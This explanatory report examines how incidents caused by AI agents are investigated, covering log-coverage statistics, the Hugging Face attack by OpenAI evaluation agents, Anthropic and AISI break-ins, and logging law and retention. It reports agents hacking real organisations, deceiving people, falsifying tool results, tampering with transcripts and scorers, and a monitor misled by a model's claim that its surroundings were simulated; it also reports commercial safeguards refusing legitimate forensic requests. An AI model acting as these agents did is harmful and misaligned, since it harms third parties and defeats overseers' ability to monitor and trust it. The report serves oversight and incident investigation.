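Suppose the first record contains n₁ events, the second contains n₂, and m events appear in both. If the second record is equally likely to capture an event whether or not the first did, the share of its events that also appear in the first, m / n₂, estimates the first record's coverage. That coverage is also n₁ / N, where N is the true number of events. Setting the two equal gives:

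N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, suppose an organisation's transcripts show 400 downloads from a hosting site, the site's access log shows 300, and 240 appear in both. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 240 = 500. The two records together contain 460 different downloads, so about 40 are missing from both.

The estimate is too low if the records tend to miss the same events. Suppose a network fault prevented both systems from recording another 100 downloads. The true total would be 600, but the three counts would not change, so the estimate would still be 500. An intruder who deleted the same events from both logs would cause the same error.

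The estimate is too high if an event in one record is less likely to appear in the other. For example, a package mirror's log of downloads from its stored copies could share almost no entries with the public registry's log, and the formula would then give a very large total. Failed matches also raise the estimate. If the investigator in the example failed to recognise 48 of the 240 shared downloads, m would fall to 192 and the estimate would rise to 625.

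METR's test uses the first half of this reasoning, with the sample of board messages as the second record. But the two records are not independent. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's location, so agents that used the board were much more likely to be in the collection than agents that did not. The 99% figure measures coverage of activity on the board well, but it probably overstates coverage of everything the agents did.

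The formula can fail badly, as the two sets of transcripts show. The sets contain 285 and 1,196 transcripts, and about 1,300 different transcripts in total, so about 181 must be in both. The formula then gives a total of about 1,900, which would mean that about 600 relevant transcripts were in neither set. If the combined total were 1,350, the estimate would rise to about 2,600. But OpenAI used different search terms for the two sets, so some transcripts that matched one search may have had little chance of matching the other. The estimates are therefore not good evidence that hundreds of agents are missing.

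### What "no evidence" is worth

An investigator who finds no record of an event needs to know how likely that would be if the event had happened. With one layer of records that captures 90% of such events, the chance of finding no record is 10%. With two independent layers that each capture 90%, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Suppose instead that the two layers share a cause of failure, such as an administrator account that can delete entries from both, and that this cause removes 5% of events from both at once. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss a share f of the remaining 95%:

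0.05 + 0.95 × f = 0.10, so f ≈ 0.053

The chance that both layers miss the event is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

Adding the second layer has cut the chance of finding nothing from 10% to about 5%, rather than to 1%.

How likely the event is after an empty search also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If p is the earlier probability and u is the chance of finding no record of a real event, the new probability is:

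p × u / (p × u + 1 − p)

This assumes that the records would not falsely show the event if it hadn't happened.

| Records searched | Chance of no record if the event happened | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Two independent layers | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Two layers with a shared cause of failure | 5.3% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

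Finding an event depends on the search as much as on the log. If a log captures 90% of events but the search finds 80% of the relevant entries, only 72% of events are both logged and found, so the chance of missing a given event is 28%.

OpenAI made a finding of this kind when it reported no evidence that another workload had fetched or run the container image that agents substituted in Artifactory. The agents made the substitution so that the image would run on the target machine in their own evaluation. If OpenAI's systems had created or restarted such a machine during that time, they could have fetched and run the image without further action by an agent.

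OpenAI does not name the records it searched for this finding or estimate their coverage, so nobody outside the company can reliably quantify that coverage. Artifactory's log and the records of the machines that would have run the image may also fail for the same reason. Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, took full control of at least one machine beneath it on July 19, and moved further into the connected systems. OpenAI later reinstalled the software on the machines it knew to be compromised, which would have erased any local log that nobody had copied first.

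The agents' behaviour provides some support for OpenAI's finding. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had learned to place modified targets in Artifactory's storage but had not found a way to make the evaluation reload them. Some joined the attack on Hugging Face partly to look for one. They would have had less reason to keep looking if the substitution had already worked, so it is less likely that the image was used successfully, though a machine could have restarted for an unrelated reason without any agent noticing.

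OpenAI could strengthen the finding by looking for records of what did run. It would list every target machine that started while the substituted image was available and check the hash of the image each one used. If every machine had a reliable record of the genuine image's hash, OpenAI could conclude that none had run the substitute. If a machine had no such record, OpenAI could not rule out that it had run the substitute.

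### The stolen Microsoft key

If the relevant logs have expired, a search that returns nothing is not evidence of whether an event happened, because it would return nothing either way. Microsoft faced this problem after a 2023 intrusion by a group it calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China.

The group broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. It got in with access tokens it had forged using a signing key Microsoft created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyber incidents, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

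Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally suggested that a system crash in April 2021 had left the key in a crash dump, a saved copy of a failed program's memory. In this account, an employee then moved the dump to a less secure network, where the group could have reached it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft called this the most probable route, but wrote that, because of its log retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft.

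In March 2024, Microsoft added that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company realised soon after publication that its account was inaccurate and told the board so in November 2023, four months before correcting it publicly. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider to an attacker with a powerful quantum computer. It still thinks operational errors probably let the key leave its secure environment. Without logs from the time, it can test whether that route was possible but may never establish that the group used it.

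Limited retention also made the start of the email intrusion uncertain. Microsoft dated it to May 15, 2023, 31 days before the US State Department first noticed unusual activity. The board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, because Microsoft's standard practice was to keep these logs for 30 days. When the first known event falls close to the beginning of the surviving log, its date may reflect when the log starts. Some evidence did support May 15, since the earliest outside server that Microsoft had linked to the operation also dated from that day.

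Other customers' logs had never existed. The State Department discovered the intrusion with the help of a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, which the Commerce Department did not have. Microsoft could turn the log on for future activity, but it had not collected the earlier data. It gave Commerce parts of another audit log and some network addresses to search for, but these were not enough for a complete assessment. Microsoft's first reports dated the access to Commerce's data to June 21, but audit logs it supplied later showed access on June 6.

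The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, used a planted test to check whether the group could have extracted email without leaving entries in the premium mailbox-access log. CISA could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it used ordinary tokens to imitate the group's method. Later analysis of the group's own tools confirmed that the imitation was accurate apart from the forgery. CISA concluded that the group could not have taken email this way without creating log entries. An organisation with a complete copy of the log could therefore treat the absence of suspicious entries as strong evidence that the group had not read its email. Commerce had no such log for the weeks before Microsoft turned it on, so its investigators could not draw that conclusion about any of its mailboxes.

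## Who reads logs this large, and how reliable is the reading?

An organisation may keep far more logs than people can read. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI redacted some of the quantities, but if the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, for example, they would total 3.9 billion. At 250 words (about 333 tokens) a minute, one person would need about 195,000 hours to read them all, or nearly a century of full-time work.

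It therefore gave most of the reading to AI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. By the team's third visit, OpenAI had raised its processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, 3.9 billion tokens would take about ten minutes. OpenAI provided the credits for the model free, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went towards analysing the message board.

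### From millions of entries to a few pages

A text search needs no AI and takes the least computing of any way to narrow down a large collection. Wijk's team used text patterns, such as the prefixes that agents put on questions and replies, to sort the 1.2 million entries on the message board. The method is fast and repeatable but can be imprecise. For example, the team also searched for messages from "trip-wires", scripts that agents left behind to report on the automated scorer after their own runs had ended. The search returned 351 entries, but the team expects that most of them were not trip-wire messages.

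The team used Sol as a classifier to find behaviour that has no fixed wording. Each search, which the team called a sweep, covered every context window in the collection. A context window is the text a model can take in at one time, and a long transcript fills many of them. For each window, Sol received a description of one kind of behaviour and listed the most relevant entries, if any. It explained what was happening in each entry, assigned a subcategory, rated its importance from 1 to 5 and justified the rating.

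Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest. It searched the surrounding transcripts, sometimes telling another agent to read one in full, and wrote a report on how common and serious the behaviour was. The researchers read these reports, checked some of the examples against the transcripts and asked for more analysis.

The team ran twelve sweeps over the full collection. It used one to find agents attacking Hugging Face, which produced the figure of about 700 participants. It used others to find agents deleting messages, deceiving people, tampering with transcripts or trying to warn a human. Several of the investigation's main findings therefore depend on how well Sol classified text.

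### Errors in METR's analysis

Some of the AI agents' errors were simple. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the team asked an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up.

The sweeps also returned false positives. The sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten hits, and the researchers counted only three to six as real. People can check all ten hits, but missed cases are harder to deal with because nobody has a list of them. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified tool results, and the team's later sweep for tampering missed falsifications by PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded the message board. The team thinks Sol struggled because the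 falsification often took place in complicated background processes.

Sometimes one sweep caught what another had missed. The sweep for deleted messages revealed that agents were also communicating through descriptive fields attached to stored files, which the sweep for communication outside the main board should have found.

Results also depended on how the team defined a behaviour. Using its final classifier, the team found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that either figure is wrong.

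Less obviously, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled the change "temporary network diagnostics". Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have too.

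This tendency matters most for findings that something was rare. Wijk and colleagues report that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people, and that the examples they found were weak. This could be because agents seldom did so, or because the analyst model tended to excuse them when they did. The researchers say their scans cannot rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

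The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The researchers had little time to read the results of three sweeps, on joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. An analysis agent could therefore have found something important that is missing from the published report.

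The researchers had no reliable protection against Sol lying in its analysis. Other instances of Sol had knowingly taken part in the attack, and the researchers worried that reading about agents helping one another might encourage Sol to do the same. They noticed no specific lie but were not confident that they would have detected one.

They thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they concluded that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The realistic alternative was to read a small sample closely, which could easily have missed the falsified tool results. AI analysis is most useful here for finding entries that a person can then check. Its counts warrant more caution, and its judgments about what an agent intended warrant the most.

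### Hugging Face's choice of model

Hugging Face had less data but needed results sooner. After language models had helped to detect an intrusion, the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to Hugging Face, the agents took hours, rather than the usual days, to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

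Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. The log was full of attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so neither the intruder's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

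Wijk and colleagues met the same obstacle when Sol's cybersecurity safeguards interfered with their work. OpenAI gave them access to Sol without those safeguards, and they describe this access as crucial. An ordinary victim of an attack can't count on getting such access during an emergency, so Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test in advance a model they can run themselves.

Hugging Face's disclosure describes how much time the AI saved but gives no measure of how accurate its analysis was. Hugging Face later compared the intruder's actions with its own server logs, which offered some protection against actions the AI had invented, because they would have had no matching entry.

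### What investigators found when they looked

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, and Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations two days later. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In one of them, Claude uploaded the malicious package described earlier.

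The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so its transcript had existed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity. The review found the incidents within a day of starting, so the delay arose because nobody had looked for them earlier. Anthropic acknowledged that more thorough reviews of transcripts or network logs, and monitoring during the runs, could have helped.

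The July review also missed an incident. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent's search to select the transcripts, and that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. The runs included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. It was the oldest of the four incidents, and Anthropic found it about seven months after it happened.

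Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million (about 1.9%) that passed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is encouraging, but four is a small number. Even if they had been a random sample of serious incidents, the exact 95% interval, calculated as it was for METR's message test, would include a detection rate as low as 40%. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. However, breaking into a system over the internet should usually leave an address in the transcript, so the first stage probably suited this kind of incident well.

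The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem much sooner, and from a different record. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on July 28. It began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. The technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) dates the activity to July 25–28, so the first action went unnoticed for at most about three days.

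| Incident | How it came to light | Time from the first action to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic reviews stored transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into another system, January 2026 | Anthropic finds transcripts that its first search had missed | About seven months |
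| Agents act against real people and organisations in AISI's test, July 2026 | AISI notices unusual network traffic | About three days at most |

AISI could see from the network traffic that something was wrong, but it had to investigate the runs to establish what the agents had done. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute examined 122 runs involving seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

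The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence that they had harmed anyone. In one case, an agent tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. An investigator could hardly make that judgment from the volume of data leaving a network.

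### When a transcript misleads its reader

Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. In this system, Claude Opus 4.8 reads transcripts after a run, and a second filter follows. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the run with the malicious package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the model's reasoning, the system flagged about 50% of the actions.

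Removing the reasoning does not always help. In another of the incidents, an internal research model eventually realised that its target was real and wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged that statement but none of the tool calls or results, so it would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning. An investigator can run the analysis with and without the reasoning and look closely at the transcripts where the results differ.

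Anthropic's first account had a similar weakness. In July the company wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thinks the models read the evidence with a bias towards continuing the task.

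In a test that supports this view, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident by itself. These instances were much more likely than the original run to conclude that the result came from a real system. An investigator could check an AI analyst the same way, by asking it to interpret a disputed tool result before it sees the agent's explanation.

Anthropic also changed the evidence in the transcripts and reran the models from points within them. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In reruns from the unmodified transcript, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. With an added record showing that the company was real and years old, the rate was about 67%. An added notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and almost all of the remaining actions only read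 data. A direct note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

These results suggest that Opus 4.7 attacked because it assumed it had permission, not because it thought the company was fake. A reader of the original transcript could have argued for either explanation. The reruns are good evidence about the original run because they show how the model tends to behave in such a situation, but they don't directly show what caused the original attack.

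### Testing the analyst

Two measures describe the accuracy of a search. Precision is the share of its hits that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds:

precision = real hits / all hits

recall = real hits / all real cases

The sweep for agents that considered warning a human had a precision of 30–60%, and its recall is unknown.

Investigators can estimate recall by planting examples. If they add 50 transcript segments that contain known tampering and the analyst model finds 45, the estimated recall is 90%, with an exact 95% interval of 78–97%. But this estimate applies only to tampering that resembles the planted examples. If those are obvious, the estimate is little evidence of how well the model finds subtle tampering. Known real incidents make better examples, as long as nobody used them to design the search.

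Another method is for people to read a random sample of what the model did not flag. Suppose a collection has 100,000 segments. The model flags 500, and people confirm that 300 of those are real. They then read 400 of the other 99,500 segments and find one case that the model missed. One in 400 suggests about 249 missed cases in total:

recall ≈ 300 / (300 + 249) ≈ 55%

The 95% interval for one case in 400 runs from about 0.006% to 1.4%, or about 6 to 1,380 missed cases. Recall could therefore be between 18% and 98%. If each segment is 10,000 tokens long, people would have spent about 200 hours reading the sample. Investigators can get more from the same effort by sampling heavily where misses are likely, such as among segments the model considered but rated as unimportant, and then weighting the results to allow for the uneven sampling.

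A second model can help find such segments. If two models read the same transcripts, people can concentrate on the entries that only one of them flagged. The second model should preferably come from another developer, since models from one company may share training methods and therefore weaknesses. Wijk's team used a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by topic, but both models were OpenAI's. Anthropic likewise used Claude to read transcripts of Claude. Companies may be unwilling to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but they could run an open-weight model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text.

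None of these tests fully protects against a dishonest analyst. A model that recognised the planted examples could report all of them and still conceal real cases. Investigators can require the model to cite the exact entry behind every claim, which makes invented claims easy to catch but does not reveal omissions. A second model is better for catching omissions, provided the two are not concealing the same things. Investigators can also start from an outside record, as METR did when it traced messages from the board back to their authors, and check whether the analyst's account includes the events that record shows.

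An investigator who publishes an error rate should also publish the model and instructions used and the kind of log tested. A single accuracy figure for Anthropic's monitor would mean little, because its results depended so heavily on whether it was given the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues describe many of their analysts' errors and measured the accuracy of their reconstructed times, but they report no measured recall for the sweeps, so readers cannot work out how far the true number of transcripts with falsified results might exceed 96.

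People make mistakes in the final account too. Anthropic corrected two details in its September assessment the day after publishing it. It had written that the malicious package was available for about 90 minutes, but it was available for less than an hour. It had also written that the internal research model broke into several neighbouring systems, but the model had tried several and entered only one.

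## Who must keep the records, for how long, and who may inspect them?

Anthropic was able to find a break-in about seven months after it happened because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, or even six months, no search could have found the incident. How long companies keep such records, and whom they show them to, depends on law, contracts and goodwill.

### The EU's logging duties

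The logging duties in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

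Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates in use. Systems for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

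Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If Mara's employer used a high-risk system to download its data, it would have to keep the system's own logs, but the hosting site could delete its access log after a week.

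Under Article 21, a provider must give the authorities access to these logs if they make a reasoned request. None of these articles gives the same right to an outside researcher or to a company whose servers the system has damaged.

The duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before they would have started to apply to stand-alone systems. The date for those systems is now December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, it is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Systems already on the market have a grace period, and the Act will generally apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date (see the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

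Even in full force, these duties would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, which is not a use listed in Annex III, and the Act largely excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market. Most coding and office agents are also not covered, unless someone uses them for a listed purpose such as ranking job applicants.

Even for the systems it covers, Article 12 does not explicitly require tamper-evident logs. A company could arguably satisfy its wording with a plain text file that any administrator can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might apply that requirement to logs, but it would not clearly prevent a company from editing its own logs.

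The Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out. Companies must decide this from their risk assessment and the system's purpose, so two companies with similar systems could keep very different logs.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy the article when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. For example, if a recruiter approves an AI's ranking of 200 applicants within two seconds, a log that records only the ranking and the approval would make this look like proper human review. The text of the article partly supports this argument, because one purpose of the logs is to help deployers monitor the system. But Article 12 requires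 only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, so it is not clear that a company must record how people and the AI worked together.

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which the two companies connected to OpenAI within days. Older logs would have been needed for the break-in that Anthropic found after seven months, and for the theft of Microsoft's signing key, which may have happened two years before anyone noticed the key being used.

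### Logging formats and their standing

An investigator who combines logs from several companies has to work out what each company's fields mean. A shared format would remove much of this work, but the formats designed for AI systems are recent, and some have more authority than others.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose software many companies use to collect logs and performance data. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the structure of records and the names of details such as the model, the number of tokens and the tool called. They leave out the text of prompts and replies unless a developer chooses to record it. This protects users, but an investigator may receive the outline of a run without its content. The conventions do not make logs tamper-evident.

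The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. It could become important in Europe, where standards bodies have been working to adopt it. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a system meets a requirement if it follows a standard that the EU has recognised for that purpose.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete record format for agents. Each entry has fields for the agent, session, action, outcome and time, and a hash that links it to the previous entry. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). According to its header, it is intended to become a standard, but the IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual draft with no intended status.

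| Format | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Names and structure for data about model requests, agents and tools | Usable, but still marked as in development in 2025, so names could change |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems | Draft international standard in 2025 |
| Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* | A full format for agent logs, including hash chains and deletion | One author's proposal; the August 2026 version expires on February 19, 2027 |

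Most usefully, Sharif requires a system to log its decision to refuse an action, or to refer it to a person, before the action could run. If a system logs a refused payment only afterwards, the entry does not prove that any check took place before the money could move. A high-risk system would also have to write an entry before and after every action that changes something outside it. These pairs would help investigators find gaps, because an authorisation without a result suggests a crash or a lost entry.

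The program that writes a log entry also records whether it wrote the entry before or after the action, so a program that is faulty or designed to deceive could record this incorrectly. Sharif's format has an optional field for a timestamp from an outside authority, which would make backdating harder.

For agents that operate at higher levels of trust, Sharif also recommends having a separate component write the log, such as a gateway that passes on the agent's requests. According to the draft, such a component has no incentive to omit or alter entries, but that is doubtful if one company runs both the agent and the gateway.

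The draft is not a reliable guide to the law, and a company could use the format and still misunderstand what it has to keep. The draft attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, but the rule is in Articles 19 and 26. The August 2026 version still states that the duties start that month, although the Omnibus had already postponed them several weeks earlier. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for the life cycle of AI systems rather than for logging.

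### What developers should keep for investigators

Ezell and colleagues identify what can cause an incident, then which records would reveal each cause. The cause may be a flaw in how developers trained or built the system, such as poor training data; something in the agent's surroundings, such as a malicious web page; or an error the agent made in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. A developer who kept only prompts and replies could identify the web page that misled an agent, but not a recent change in training that made the agent easier to mislead.

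They therefore want developers to keep a change log for each model version, covering its training data, feedback, training methods and surrounding software. They give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. Users' transcripts would have shown the flattery but not the changes that caused it.

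Ezell and colleagues want developers to store every input and output with the time, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and identifiers for the model or component involved. To rerun an incident, investigators may also need the random seed, other settings, and access to the same version of the model.

Records of tool use should include what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before and after. Suppose an agent buys a printer that its user did not want. If the printer was already in the shopping cart when the agent started, the user or an earlier session may have put it there. A transcript that starts at the checkout page might make the agent look solely responsible.

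Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs and that investigators receive fuller ones on request. They do not want developers to publish all of this information. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs, so the databases can put incidents with different causes in the same category. The paper cites two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar harm. One was caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign, so they would need different fixes.

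They recommend that developers keep logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. Developers could also keep logs for longer from the start if an agent makes purchases, helps with financial decisions or reads about weapons. An extension only works if someone notices the incident before the default period ends. With a default of 30 days, Anthropic would have deleted the transcript of its April 2026 incident about two months before it began to look.

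### The case against keeping everything

A complete log of an AI system can reveal a lot about its users, who ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. If an agent has access to someone's email, the log may also include messages from people who never agreed to use AI. European data-protection law generally requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. The possibility of helping a future investigation is a weak reason to keep every conversation indefinitely.

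A large store of logs is also a target for intruders, because transcripts can contain passwords, access tokens and confidential files. An intruder who obtained a year of an organisation's transcripts might learn more than from any single machine the agents used. Deleting old logs limits the damage from such a breach.

Cost is a weaker objection to keeping transcripts than to keeping other records. The 3.9 billion tokens in the earlier illustration of METR's transcripts would take up about 16 gigabytes at four bytes a token, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The main costs are protecting and reading the transcripts. Detailed records of operating-system activity are much larger, and collecting them slows the machines.

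Another objection is that a company cannot guarantee that only incident investigators will see the logs. For example, the New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, wanted to examine ChatGPT's outputs for copies of its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted and expected OpenAI to erase within 30 days.

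OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. The duty to preserve new data lasted more than four months and covered conversations unrelated to the newspaper articles in dispute. It ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside.

The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, under which OpenAI never stored their prompts and replies. Such agreements appeal to law firms and hospitals because a court can order a company to keep data it promised to delete after 30 days, but the company cannot hand over text it never stored. However, if one of those customers' agents caused harm, an investigator would have no prompts or replies to read. Anthropic gave investigation more weight than this kind of privacy when it decided to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models.

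The dispute then turned to who could see the chats. News organisations had sought 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only relevant chats. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying information, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

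OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. If so, about 2,000 of the 20 million chats were relevant, and lawyers would gain access to nearly 20 million irrelevant ones to find them. But a search by OpenAI would have returned only chats that matched its search terms, and the plaintiffs could not have measured what the search missed. The court also considered that chats without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. The plaintiffs had good reason to want the whole sample, though the users whose chats it contained had no part in the dispute.

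Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous, because someone who describes a rare illness, an employer and a small town may still be easy to identify. The court therefore also relied on a protective order, which restricts who may see the chats and what they may do with them.

### Ways to keep less

An operator can store a hash of a prompt instead of the prompt. If Mara has kept her own copy, she can later prove that it matches what the agent received. But hashing doesn't hide short or predictable text well. A computer that tries a million hashes a second can test all one billion possible nine-digit identity numbers in about 17 minutes. Adding a secret random value to each prompt before hashing prevents this kind of guessing as long as the value stays secret.

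Deleting one entry from a hash chain is harder, because the next entry contains its hash. Sharif's format replaces the deleted entry with a marker that keeps the original hash, so that software checking the chain can accept the break. But once the entry's text is gone, nobody can recompute that hash or confirm that the marker's link to earlier entries is genuine. Someone could rewrite those earlier entries and adjust the marker to match. The format's closing entry has a hash covering the whole session, which would expose the change if an outsider held a copy. It is simpler to keep personal text outside the chain and put only its hash in the entry, so that the operator can erase the text without changing the chain.

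Redaction removes sensitive details and leaves the rest readable, but an investigator may need a removed account name or token to match two logs. The operator can reduce this problem by replacing each sensitive value with its own code, used wherever that value appears. An investigator can then see that two entries involve the same token without being able to use it.

Another option is to keep the full log but restrict who can open it. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes, in which investigators work on the developer's premises or through a special interface. An operator could also encrypt old logs and divide the key with an outside body, so that neither could read them alone. This would stop employees from casually browsing users' logs, but it would not by itself prevent a court from obtaining them.

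Tiered retention reduces the amount of sensitive text an operator holds as records age. For example, an operator could keep full transcripts for 30 days, tool calls without their contents for six months, and hashes and totals for several years. An investigator who arrived after a year could still establish that an agent had been active and check any surviving copy of its transcript against the hashes. Some companies already use tiers. Anthropic keeps a customer's conversation for longer if its classifiers flag a violation, but an incident the classifiers miss stays in the shortest tier, and people are also likely to take longer to notice it.

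### METR's terms at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows how sealed access can work. METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on July 29, 2026, and Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR received free model credits but no other payment.

The agreement limited the team to seven questions. Six were close to questions METR suggested in an earlier proposal for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates. The team was not to investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions may matter more than the sequence of events in July to anyone deciding whether OpenAI's models are safe to use.

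The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI's staff decided what to supply. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and the team started with about 80 transcripts. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day, so the team warned in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

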